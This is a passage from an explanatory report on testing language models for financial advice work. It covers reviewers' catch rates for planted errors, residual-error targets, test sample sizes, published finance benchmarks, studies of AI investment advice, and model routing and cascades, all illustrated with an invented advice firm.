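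Planted errors can also be too hard. A test writer trying to be clever may choose a discrepancy too subtle for any reasonable adviser to find, or one that depends on a document the adviser can't open. Real models also make absurd mistakes that nobody would miss, and advisers learn what mistakes to expect from a tool they use every day.

How often errors appear also matters. In the trials with doctors, between a fifth and a half of the cases contained errors, far more than most firms would tolerate in live work. Advisers who know a test is running may also look harder than usual. Planting occasional errors over ten weeks should be more realistic than a one-afternoon exam, but advisers may still relax once the ten weeks end, which is a reason to keep planting a few all year.

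Compliance can make the errors more realistic by having the model produce them. For example, it can delete the retirement date from a copy of the meeting summary and have the model write a new draft from that copy. The mistake then affects the whole draft, as a real one would.

The firm can also estimate the catch rate for real errors. Suppose that over 12 weeks advisers correctly refuse 80 of 2,400 drafts and approve the other 2,320. Compliance checks a random 116 of the approved drafts against the original sources and finds serious errors in two. That suggests about 40 misses among all the approved drafts, and a catch rate of 80 out of 120, or 67%. This is close to the result for planted errors, but it rests on only two flawed drafts. The true number of misses could plausibly be from about 5 to 140, which would put the catch rate between 94% and 36%. Compliance will miss some errors too,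 so the real rate is probably a little lower than estimated.

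## Setting an accuracy target and testing a model against it

Once a firm has measured its catch rate, it can work out how accurate its model has to be. If the model errs at rate *e* and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the residual error, meaning the share of outputs that are wrong and still reach clients, is:

residual error = *e* × (1 − *c*)

The invented firm's advisers caught 70% of planted errors, so about 30% of wrong pension drafts get past them. If the firm wants no more than 0.3% of its recommendations to reach clients with a serious error, the model can be wrong at most 1% of the time (0.3% ÷ 0.3).

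### Choosing the limit

The firm should base the limit on how much harm it will accept, which is easier to judge as a number of clients than as a percentage. It sends out 10,400 pension recommendations a year, so a rate of 0.3% means about 31 clients get seriously wrong advice. Some of them will ignore it or lose little, but others could lose much of their retirement income.

Advisers made mistakes before they had a model, which is a reason to accept a limit above zero, however uncomfortable that is. Suppose compliance rechecked 1,000 recommendations from that time and found serious errors in five. At that rate, about 52 clients a year were getting bad advice. A limit of 31 would be an improvement, and the firm could defend it to a regulator more easily than an arbitrary round number.

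The firm is far from meeting this limit. Its recheck of approved drafts suggested that about 5% of the model's drafts had serious errors and that 1.7% of all drafts, or over 170 a year, reached clients with one. To meet the limit with the same model, advisers would have to catch 94% of errors, and no remedy with a measured effect comes close to that. The firm needs to get a better model or use its current one for a narrower range of work.

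The 1% target is also uncertain, because the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which would put the allowed error rate between about 0.7% and 1.6%. A cautious firm would use the lower figure. The catch rate may also fall when the model improves, because people check less when they rarely find anything. If it fell to 50%, a model with a 1% error rate would have a residual error of 0.5%. So the firm should measure *c* again after it changes models.

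The firm has a second reviewer for drafts that recommend giving up a guaranteed income. If that person independently caught 70% of what the first one missed, the remaining error rate would be 1% × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09%, or about two clients a year. But the two reviewers work from the same notes and will tend to miss the same things, so the true figure is probably higher.

The same formula gives targets for the other uses. These limits and catch rates are invented:

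| Use | Acceptable residual error | Catch rate | Allowed model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. Pension recommendations | 0.3% | 70% | 1% |
| E. Rebalancing by an agent | 0.4% | 60% | 1% |
| C. Client letters with figures | 0.5% | 80% | 2.5% |
| B. Library answers | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The library answers are in a lower tier than the letters but need a slightly more accurate model. Nobody routinely checks the answers before use, so the model has to meet the limit by itself.

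### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the firm tries a new model on old pension cases and finds no errors. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gets one case right with probability 0.99, and *n* cases in a row with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 cases. A clean run of 299 therefore lets the firm say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. (For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of cases. No errors in 100 cases suggests a rate below about 3%.)

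Two errors in 300 cases would not show that a model meets the limit, even though the measured error rate is only 0.67%. A model with a true error rate of 2.1% would have about a 5% chance of making two or fewer errors, so the upper bound on the true rate is near 2.1%. If advisers catch 70% of errors, the residual error rate could be as high as 0.63%, about twice the limit.

A strict test will also reject many good models. The firm can reduce this problem by using more cases and allowing a few errors. Each row below gives the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%:

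| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a model with a 0.5% error rate passes | Chance that a model with a 0.2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |

At 30 minutes per draft, grading 299 cases takes about 150 hours and grading 773 takes about 390. That's a lot of specialists' time, but the firm already plans to spend 215 hours a week on review. It might start with 299 cases and reject any model that makes several errors early on, which would avoid most of the grading time for weak models.

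The firm has to choose a row before it sees the results. If it stops at 299 cases when the model has made no errors but keeps testing when it has made some, a bad model gets extra chances to pass. Testing many models causes the same problem. If ten models all had an error rate of exactly 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would get through 299 cases without an error. The firm could retest the model it picks on new cases. It should do this anyway if its staff have been adjusting the instructions to fix mistakes on the original cases, because the model may now do well on those cases but not on others.

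All of this assumes the graders notice every error. If they noticed only 70%, as the advisers did, finding no errors in 299 drafts would show only that the true error rate was below about 1.4%. Graders should work from the original sources and have no deadline, and a second specialist should regrade at least some of the drafts marked correct.

### Which cases to use

A test measures the model's error rate only on the cases it includes. Suppose 90% of the firm's clients have straightforward finances, and the model gets 0.3% of their drafts wrong. The other 10% have a divorce, a business or several old pensions, and the model gets 8% of theirs wrong. The overall error rate is 1.07%, just over the target, but a test made only of straightforward cases would give 0.3%. A random sample of last year's clients would avoid this problem, but examples from the vendor probably wouldn't.

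The test inputs should be realistic too. If the drafting model will work from meeting summaries that sometimes omit things, the test should use those summaries, not tidied-up versions.

The wording of a request also affects the advice a model gives. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. They found that the advice relied less on crude rules of thumb when the researchers wrote a structured prompt that set out the person's finances and mentioned lifetime planning. A firm whose technical team tests a model with carefully written prompts may therefore get better results than its advisers will get with prompts they write quickly between meetings.

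Rare and costly errors need their own test set. Suppose one client in 500 is seriously ill and would lose valuable benefits for a spouse by transferring a pension. A random sample of 300 cases has about a 55% chance of including no such client. The firm could write 60 such cases with varied details. If the model got all of them right, the firm could be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about 5% of such cases wrong. That is a weak result by itself, but these clients make up only 0.2% of the total, so errors in their cases would affect at most about one client in 10,000.

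The firm shouldn't mix these 60 cases into the main sample. They would make up a sixth of the test, and the result would no longer estimate the error rate for ordinary clients.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

One wrong number can ruin a pension draft, while a clumsy paragraph can leave the advice sound. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, scores answers in a way that allows for this difference and that a firm could copy. Its *Finance Agent v2* gives each question several weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails any dealbreaker scores zero, however good the rest is. Vals also reports a stricter score that counts an answer only if it passes every check, and models scored 11 to 13 points lower on that measure.

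*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, does something similar for conduct. An adviser that guarantees returns, makes up product facts or pressures the client fails outright. The test scores accuracy separately, on a scale from 0 to 2.

For pension drafts, the dealbreakers might be errors in the retirement date, the income the client would give up, any guaranteed benefits or the recommendation itself. A draft with any of these errors counts towards the 1%. The firm can record poor wording separately and fix it without rejecting the model.

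Vals has three language models grade the answers, which is cheap enough to repeat often. But if the graders missed one bad draft in three, a model with a 1.5% error rate would appear to meet a firm's 1% target. Automatic graders are more useful for catching obvious failures before specialists spend time on them.

Morgan Stanley had its own advisers do some of the grading. In September 2023 it launched an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to give advisers access to about 100,000 research reports and documents (Fortune, 2023). The bank had first tested it with 1,000 advisers, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*.

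OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* describes how advisers and prompt engineers (people who write and refine a model's instructions) graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The team then used the grades to improve the prompts. For a later tool that summarises client meetings, Morgan Stanley built test sets covering different types of meeting and checked whether the model captured the agreed actions without introducing errors. The bank also ran a fixed set of sample questions every day to find weaknesses.

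The daily questions are probably the easiest part for a smaller firm to copy. By rerunning 50 library questions with known answers each morning, the invented firm would quickly notice if a supplier's update had broken something. Fifty questions can reveal a sudden drop in accuracy, but they are too few to show that the error rate is below 2%.

OpenAI wrote this account about its own customer, and it gives no error rate or pass mark. It reports that over 98% of adviser teams use the assistant, which shows that the tool is popular but not that it is accurate. Users can miss errors, as did the doctors who sent out faulty AI drafts they thought were safe.

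### How accurate models are on financial work

Published tests can help a firm decide which models to try. Most cover analysts' work, such as finding and combining numbers from company filings, because a grader can check the answers. An early example was FinanceBench (2023), a set of questions about public companies' filings.

Vals has run several versions of its test for agents doing the work of junior financial analysts. OpenAI's o3 model scored 48.3% on the original 2025 version, as The Decoder reported. By May 2026 the best score was 64.37%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Vals then made the questions harder and the grading stricter, and the best score in June was 57.86%. The current results, from Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, are for version 2.1 as of November 19, 2026:

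| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 69.47% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 68.56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.85% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 67.54% |
| Qwen 4 Max | Alibaba | 66.68% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 60.75% |

The gaps between the top scores are too small to mean much. Version 2 used 450 test questions, so a score near 69% has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. Inkling 2 Small scored within that margin of the leader and costs a small fraction as much.

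A model that scores 69% won't necessarily get 31% of pension drafts wrong, because Vals wrote the questions to be hard and scores in June varied widely by type of work. The best models got over 70% on earnings analysis and on general questions about filings, but no model got above 23% on financial modelling, which requires many linked calculations.

Some answers marked wrong are debatable. One test question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no for both years. A model replied that Centene owed nothing when treated as a single company but did pay rebates on some local plans, and it gave the figures. It lost marks on both years, though a client might well have found its answer more useful than a plain "no". A firm that writes its own questions will have the same problem, and should have two specialists agree on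 each expected answer before the test.

A test can stop being informative well before models reach 100%. According to Vals AI's *CorpFin*, the company no longer runs new models on its test of long credit agreements because scores have levelled off, although the best score was only 73.19% in August 2026.

Longer tasks are closer to what an adviser does with a client's file. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested 22 model set-ups on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each task came with about 19 files, some of which contradicted each other. The best set-up, GPT-6 Astra with maximum reasoning, met 57.6% of the experts' criteria, but the top four set-ups were statistically indistinguishable. The leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that mattered to the decision and then didn't act on it.

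The 58-year-old client's draft had a very similar error, where the arithmetic was right but the retirement age was wrong. The firm's advisers were also worst at catching this kind of error. If most of a new model's remaining errors are of this kind, the 44% catch rate for missing or outdated facts is a better guide than the overall 70%, and the allowed error rate falls to about 0.5%.

### What studies of AI investment advice have found

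Advice is harder to grade than analysis because good advisers can disagree about how much a client should hold in shares. Researchers therefore mostly study what the advice depends on, or compare it with standard economic theory.

Choukhmane and colleagues took the second approach. They used GPT-5.2 to answer requests people had written, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice throughout their lives. The advice was closer to theory than the respondents' actual behavior was. It led nearly everyone to build up savings and invest in diversified funds, with less in shares as they aged. But it cut spending too sharply after a job loss, even for people with enough savings, and let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. The main results were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

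The advice also differed by gender. When the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests, the model recommended that men put more into diversified share funds. The labels accounted for about a third of the gap in advice between men and women, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Labels for race had essentially no effect. An advice firm can run this test cheaply by changing only the client's gender in, say, 100 old cases and comparing the drafts. A consistent gap would be hard to justify to a client or a regulator, even if each draft looked suitable.

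Models may also rely too heavily on a single fact about a client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the profiles of 1,000 made-up clients and a menu of 20 products. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client's details, and checked which details its predictions depended on. For most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4's recommendations depended more evenly on the client's details. Letting the models search the web made portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

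Someone reading the recommendations one at a time would probably miss this, because each comes with a sensible explanation that mentions the client's age and income. The pattern appears only across many clients. Newer models than the ones in this study also depend heavily on the same answer.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used a US survey that asked the same households about their willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009. About 41% of the households gave a different answer the second time. The researchers gave each model the details of 800 households twice, changing only this answer. Where the answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt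 moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Advice should change when a client's attitude to risk changes, and the 2008 financial crisis may have changed some people's attitudes. But a six-month retest with no crisis in between gave similar results, so a model may well recommend a very different portfolio because of a client's passing mood. Human advisers who rely on a single answer would do the same, but Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

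Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some models' recommendations steadier, but it also raised the recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who were unwilling to take any risk. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better in a scripted test. When the client then corrected the answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. This supports the invented firm's plan to spend three minutes confirming each client's profile before the model drafts anything.

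These studies show a firm which faults to test for, but they don't measure *e*, how often a particular model would give one of the firm's clients seriously wrong advice.

### Being right once and being right every time

Most scores give a model credit for getting a question right on one attempt. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models could keep getting easy questions right. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the wording, objects or layout vary slightly within each group (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

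The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate the problem for pension drafts. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved understanding images. A drafting model mostly reads text, though it may have to read a scanned pension statement or a chart.

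Still, small error rates add up quickly. If errors occur at random, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. A drafting model with a 1% error rate, the invented firm's target, would get through a week of 200 drafts without an error only about 13% of the time.

A firm can check how consistent a model is on the firm's own work by rewording its test questions, as Hong Kong's regulator expects for high-risk uses. Older models could be extremely sensitive to how a question was presented. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) cites research in which formatting changes alone moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 points. Current models seem much steadier on investment questions. When Bakshi and colleagues tried three rewritten prompts, the effect of changing the client's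 risk answer stayed within about 2.5 points of the effect with the original prompt.

The rewordings have to mean the same thing, which is hard to achieve. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five wordings of each investment question, including "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" and "List five most promising investment sectors at present." A careful analyst might answer these differently, because the top sectors today may not be the most promising ones. For pension cases, an adviser should read each set of wordings and remove any that change the question.

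The invented firm runs its test on 40 old pension cases in three steps:

1. It gives the model the same prompt five times for each case. The recommendation changes in two of the 40 cases, which shows how much the model varies by chance.
2. It then uses five different wordings for each case. The recommendation changes in six cases, so the wording probably matters in about four.
3. Finally, it changes one important fact in each case, such as moving the retirement date from 65 to 59, where specialists agree that the advice should change. The model changes its recommendation in 33 cases and keeps it in seven.

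In the last step, specialists review the six cases where the recommendation changed with the wording. They find that four were finely balanced, so either recommendation was defensible. The bigger problem is the seven cases where the model failed to account for the new fact, because its advice was wrong in all of them.

These 40 cases produced 440 drafts, more than the 299 needed for the accuracy test, but the firm can't count them towards it because drafts about the same client tend to be right or wrong together. Five drafts about one client provide much less evidence than drafts about five different clients. Even if every draft had been correct, 40 clients would show only that the error rate was below about 7%.

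## Choosing a model for each tier

For pension drafts, the accuracy target limits the invented firm to models that are wrong at most 1% of the time, which excludes the one it uses now. Several models at very different prices may meet the target, and some of the firm's jobs may not need a language model.

### The Financial Stability Board's selection practice

The FSB's June 2026 draft suggests choosing AI systems based on the firm's business objectives, its operational and technical needs, and how material and risky the use is. The final version keeps much the same test, according to DIGIT. A firm decides what type of AI suits the job, and whether to build it, buy it or use open-source tools. It considers the effect on customers, the data and skills it has, its legal duties, its dependence on suppliers, and costs, which include staff time, energy and backup plans as well as the supplier's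 fees.

The FSB warns that the most complex model isn't always the most appropriate. In one of its case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the non-AI model already in use. In tests, the new model didn't consistently do better, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in live use. The new model was also harder to assess. The bank postponed it and kept using the old one.

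The practice gives no weights for these factors, so a firm could use it to justify almost any choice. It helps to separate requirements, such as a minimum accuracy or a ban on sending client data to a supplier, from factors the firm can trade off. The firm can then reject every option that fails a requirement and compare the rest on cost.

### Six ways to handle a job

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost and delay | Privacy | Ease of testing |
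|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or specialised model | Can be high on a narrow job, but often weaker on unusual cases | Low | The firm may be able to run it on its own machines | Easier, because the job is narrow |
| Leading general model | Usually highest on varied work | Higher | Client data usually goes to a supplier | Harder, because the outputs vary so much |
| More reasoning time | Helps with some problems that take several steps | Adds to both | No change | The reasoning it shows may not be how it reached the answer |
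| Retrieval from approved documents | Fewer invented facts, if it finds the right document | Adds a search and more text to read | The firm must control who can retrieve what | The firm can test the search and the answer separately |
| Ordinary software for calculations | Exact, if the inputs are right | Very low | Data can stay in the firm | Easiest, because the same input gives the same output |
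| Refusal and referral to a person | Avoids the model's errors in cases it handles badly | Staff time, and perhaps days of waiting | A colleague sees the data | The firm must check for needless refusals as well as missed ones |

The FSB describes an insurer that gave its claims staff a language model with retrieval and a reasoning feature. The insurer knew of research showing that the steps a model describes may differ from the ones it used, so it didn't treat the model's stated reasoning as proof. It gave the model to only some of the staff at first, required qualified people to check the output, and sent none of it directly to customers.

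Mills notes that smaller models designed for narrow uses are often easier to test against known outcomes. If a model only has to extract a client's retirement date and debts from a meeting transcript, the firm can write down the right answers and count the mistakes, which is harder to do for a whole recommendation.

Ordinary software could take over much of the rebalancing in use E. If a client has $66,000 of shares in a $100,000 portfolio and the target is 60%, the software can calculate by subtraction that the client should sell $6,000. A language model is more useful for reading a note in the file such as "don't sell the shares I inherited".

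Refusal works best when a rule outside the model triggers it. The invented firm could stop the model from drafting a pension recommendation if the client is seriously ill or the adviser hasn't confirmed the client's profile. If the rule stopped ten of the 200 drafts a week and an adviser needed two hours to write each one by hand, the extra work would take 20 hours a week. The firm could manage that, but not the 200 hours it would need if the rule stopped half the drafts.

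### Working out the expected cost of a case

Among the options that meet its requirements, a firm can choose the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

The last term is the residual error rate times *L*, the average loss when an error reaches the client. Suppose a cheaper model is wrong 4% of the time and costs $0.02 a case, while a better one is wrong 1% of the time and costs $1. These figures, like the losses and review costs below, are invented.

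The firm might use either model to recommend when a client should withdraw money, where a serious error costs the client $5,000 in tax. An adviser's review costs $50 and catches 70% of errors. Or the firm might use either one to write a meeting summary that nobody reviews, where an error costs $5 in wasted time.

| Case | Model | Model cost | Review cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
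| Recommendation | Cheaper | $0.02 | $50 | $60.00 | $110.02 |
| Recommendation | Better | $1.00 | $50 | $15.00 | $66.00 |
| Summary | Cheaper | $0.02 | $0 | $0.20 | $0.22 |
| Summary | Better | $1.00 | $0 | $0.05 | $1.05 |

For the recommendation, the better model saves $45 in expected loss for an extra $0.98. For the summary, it saves only $0.15, so it isn't worth the extra price. Without review, the better model is worth using once an error costs more than about $33. If review catches 70% of errors, that threshold rises to about $109.

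The answer changes if advisers use the summaries to make recommendations. Suppose they use one in ten this way, and a fifth of the errors in those summaries concern a fact that could lead to a $5,000 loss. Advisers caught only 44% of planted errors involving missing or outdated facts, so each error in such a summary would add an expected loss of $560 (0.2 × 0.56 × $5,000). Averaged over all the summaries, an error would cost about $61 instead of $5. The better model would then save $1.83 a summary and be worth buying for all 2,000 a week, even if the firm couldn't tell in advance which ones advisers would use for recommendations.

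A cheaper solution is for advisers to confirm the important facts with the client before the model drafts anything, as the firm plans. Errors in the summaries should then rarely reach a recommendation. Confirming the facts takes ten hours a week, or $1,000 at the same hourly rate as review. Using the better model for every summary would cost an extra $1,960 and still leave a quarter of the errors. So the firm should confirm the facts and keep the cheap model for summaries.

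The formula is better for comparing models than for deciding whether to review at all. With the better model, reviewing the withdrawal advice costs $50 and prevents only $35 of expected loss, but the adviser needs a reasonable basis for the advice whatever the result of the calculation. That result also depends heavily on *L*. The 58-year-old client would have given up an income that costs $70,000 more to replace than the lump sum on offer, and with a loss that size the same review prevents $490 of expected loss.

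As with the tier scores, *L* should be the client's loss. Many clients never discover a mistake, so a firm that counted only the compensation it expects to pay would buy models that are too cheap.

### Finding the real price

Suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. A low price per token can mislead if the model writes a lot. Suppose one model charges $5 per million tokens and uses 40,000 to reason through and write a draft, while another charges $15 and uses 4,000. The first costs $0.20 for the writing and the second $0.06. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, makes a similar point about speed, noting that time per token makes a terse model and a wordy one look equally cheap even though the wordy one costs far more per request. A firm should therefore compare prices using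 the bill for its own test cases.

Prices also change quickly. Mills cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold. Total spending still seems to be rising, because firms use AI more widely and for harder work. If the price of the better model in the example fell from $1 to below $0.17, it would be worth using even for ordinary summaries. The firm should redo the calculation whenever prices change substantially.

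### How a cascade works

A firm can also use two models for the same job. In a cascade:

1. A cheap model answers the question.
2. The system gives the answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, the user gets the cheap model's answer.
4. If it doesn't, the system passes the question to a better and more expensive model.

A router is similar but chooses the model before either has answered, which avoids paying twice for the same question.

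*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early demonstration, used a small trained model to score each answer. The system also learned which models to try, in what order, and what score to accept at each step. It matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost. Prices of the models then available differed by up to a factor of 100, which left room for large savings.

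*RouteLLM* (2024) instead trained routers to predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the training data included 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Votes like these show which answer people preferred but reveal little about how much harm a wrong answer would have done. A voter may well prefer a fluent answer that gets a tax allowance wrong.

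A system can get a confidence score by asking the model to state a number, having it check its own answer, or asking it the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. Agreement can be misleading because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty (how much a model's answers vary) from confidence (the estimated chance that a particular answer is right).

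Stated confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of marking students' work, describes early results from using it this way as modest. It also cites research on marking short answers in which sending low-confidence cases to people cut serious errors to zero on roughly half the test data. That result is encouraging, but a firm would have to repeat the test on its own work.

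### What recent results show about routing

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether a model would succeed from its internal calculations before it wrote anything. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers used these predictions to choose among five model set-ups:

| How the system chose a model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.0% | $1.00 |
| By predicted success | 94.1% | $0.43 |
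| Perfectly, knowing which models would succeed | 97.8% | $0.42 |

Compared with random choice, prediction more than halved the cost and slightly improved accuracy. But random choice is a weak comparison, since a firm could pick one good model and use it every time. Perfect choice cost about the same as prediction and was 3.7 points more accurate, so the predictions sent some questions to the wrong model. No real system can choose perfectly, because it would need to know the right answers in advance. Prediction also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which suppliers of commercial models generally don't provide.

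The invented firm tries a cascade on its 5,000 library answers a week. The cheaper model gets 200 wrong. The system passes 1,000 questions to the better model, including 150 that the cheaper model got wrong. These questions are harder than average, and the better model gets 30 of the 1,000 wrong. The cheaper model's other 50 wrong answers had high scores, so they go straight to advisers.

| | Cheaper model only | Cascade | Better model only |
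|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost per week | $100 | $1,100 | $5,000 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 80 | 50 |
| Error rate | 4% | 1.6% | 1% |

Relying on the score let 50 wrong answers through and escalated 850 right ones, which cost the firm $850 for little benefit. A higher threshold would catch more errors but waste more money.

For library answers, the cascade looks like a good choice. It meets the 2% limit, which the cheaper model alone doesn't. Using the better model for everything would cost $3,900 more and prevent 30 more errors, or $130 for each error prevented. Most mistakes in background answers probably cost less than that.

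The same cascade would be a bad choice for the 200 pension drafts. It would save $156 a week in model costs, but it would raise the error rate from 1% to 1.6%. That would mean 1.2 more wrong drafts a week, and advisers would miss about 0.36 of them. At $5,000 each, the missed errors would add $1,800 a week in expected losses. The cascade would also fail to meet the firm's accuracy target.

### Why an easy question can need the better model

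Most routers send hard questions to the better model. For advice, the size of the possible loss matters too, and it can be large even when the question is easy. For example, an adviser might ask for the deadline to claim a client's guaranteed annuity rate. The answer is one line in the pension documents, so a router would probably choose the cheap model. Suppose that model is wrong 0.5% of the time, the better one is wrong 0.2% of the time, and missing the deadline costs $70,000. The better model then costs $0.98 more but reduces the expected loss by $210.

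Comparing two fund managers' investment philosophies for an internal memo is much harder. Suppose the cheap model gets this wrong 20% of the time and the better one 8%. If an error wastes $5 of someone's time, the better model saves an average of only $0.60 per request. It improves accuracy far more here than on the annuity question, but it isn't worth the price.

Research on routing often leaves out the loss from a wrong answer that someone believes. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) formally analyzes when to start with one model and escalate to another, and part of its result depends on each model's price divided by its chance of success. By that measure, the firm's cheaper model costs about $0.02 per success and the better one $1.01, so the cheaper one looks nearly 50 times better. This measure is sensible when users notice a failure and can try again, but it doesn't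 account for the loss when they believe a wrong answer.

The invented firm therefore sets a minimum model for each tier, and routes by difficulty only within a tier. Ordinary software also looks for library questions that mention deadlines, guarantees or giving up a pension, and sends them straight to the better model. It will flag some harmless questions, but each false alarm costs less than a dollar.

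| Use | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | The cheap model, with advisers confirming the facts that recommendations depend on |
| B. Library answers | A cascade with retrieval from approved documents, and the better model for high-stakes questions |
| C. Client letters with figures | The cheap model for the wording, and ordinary software to insert the figures |
| D. Pension recommendations | A leading general model that meets the 1% target, with retrieval, a tested calculator and referral of cases it shouldn't draft |
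| E. Rebalancing by an agent | Ordinary software to calculate the trades, and the better model to read instructions in the client's file |

### How institutions combine models

Stripe, Revolut, Visa and Mastercard have all built their own specialised models, according to Mills, who gives fraud detection and payments as examples of the tasks such models handle. These companies have huge numbers of transactions to learn from, and a fraud model can score each one quickly. An advice firm with 20,000 clients has no comparable data, so it would usually do better to buy a model. The example doesn't show how these companies choose among language models.

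Mills expects more firms to use mixed systems by 2030, with general models alongside specialised ones and tools that check their outputs. The FSB describes a lender that plans to run a new machine-learning model alongside its old non-AI one and compare their results. The FSB also suggests that firms test "challenger" models against the one in use to see whether they do better.

The invented firm could use a challenger model from another supplier to draft the same pension cases, at about $200 a week, and send disagreements to a specialist. The challenger should work from the original meeting notes so that it doesn't repeat mistakes in the summary.

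### Retesting when the supplier changes the model

Mills counted more than 20 leading models released between late 2025 and July 2026, along with hundreds of smaller variants. A new version may be better on average and worse at the firm's work. The FSB suggests putting change notification in contracts, reading suppliers' release notes for new AI features that nobody has approved, and repeating the tests the firm ran before launch. The invented firm turns this into a procedure:

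1. **Control the version.** The firm asks the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of changes.
2. **Find every use affected.** When notice arrives, the person responsible checks the register for all uses of that model, including software from other vendors that runs on it.
3. **Rerun the old cases.** The current version passed the 299-case pension test with no errors, so the firm has 299 drafts that specialists have marked correct. Software compares the new drafts with these and finds that the recommendation or a key figure differs in 24. Specialists read those 24, which takes 12 hours instead of 150, plus a small random sample of the rest in case the comparison missed something.
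4. **Add new cases.** The firm includes 50 recent clients, because the old cases won't cover new products or tax rules. It also runs some cases several times over a few days to see whether the answers are stable.
5. **Check the rest of the system.** A score of 0.8 from the new version may not mean what it did before, so the firm resets the cascade's threshold. It also recalculates the cost per case, since the new version may write more.
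6. **Apply the pass mark set beforehand.** If the specialists find that three of the 24 changed drafts are wrong, the new version fails, however much better its other drafts read.
7. **Introduce it gradually.** If it passes, ten advisers use it for two weeks while the others keep the old version. The firm then measures the catch rate again.

Lower tiers need a shorter procedure. For meeting summaries, the team could run a short trial and have its manager approve the change. Following the full procedure for every use would take so much time that the firm might put off useful updates, including security fixes.

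The supplier may withdraw the old version before a new one passes the firm's tests. The FSB suggests exit plans that include switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand. At two hours a draft, the invented firm's advisers could write all 200 weekly pension recommendations themselves in 400 hours, or four hours per adviser. This would be tiring, but they could do it for a few weeks while the firm tests a replacement properly.

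## Supervising advice and trades that no person checks one by one

Some advice and trades reach clients without anyone reading them first. A firm that works this way has to supervise the system that produces them, and do much of that work before the first client arrives.

### Automated advisers and the SEC staff's 2017 guidance

Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, have worked like this for more than a decade. The SEC (2017) describes them as registered investment advisers that use algorithms to give advice online, often with limited human interaction. In February 2017 its staff issued guidance on how robo-advisers could meet their duties under the Advisers Act. The guidance covers disclosure, suitability and compliance programmes, according to Morgan Lewis (2017), and the staff thought it might also help other kinds of adviser.

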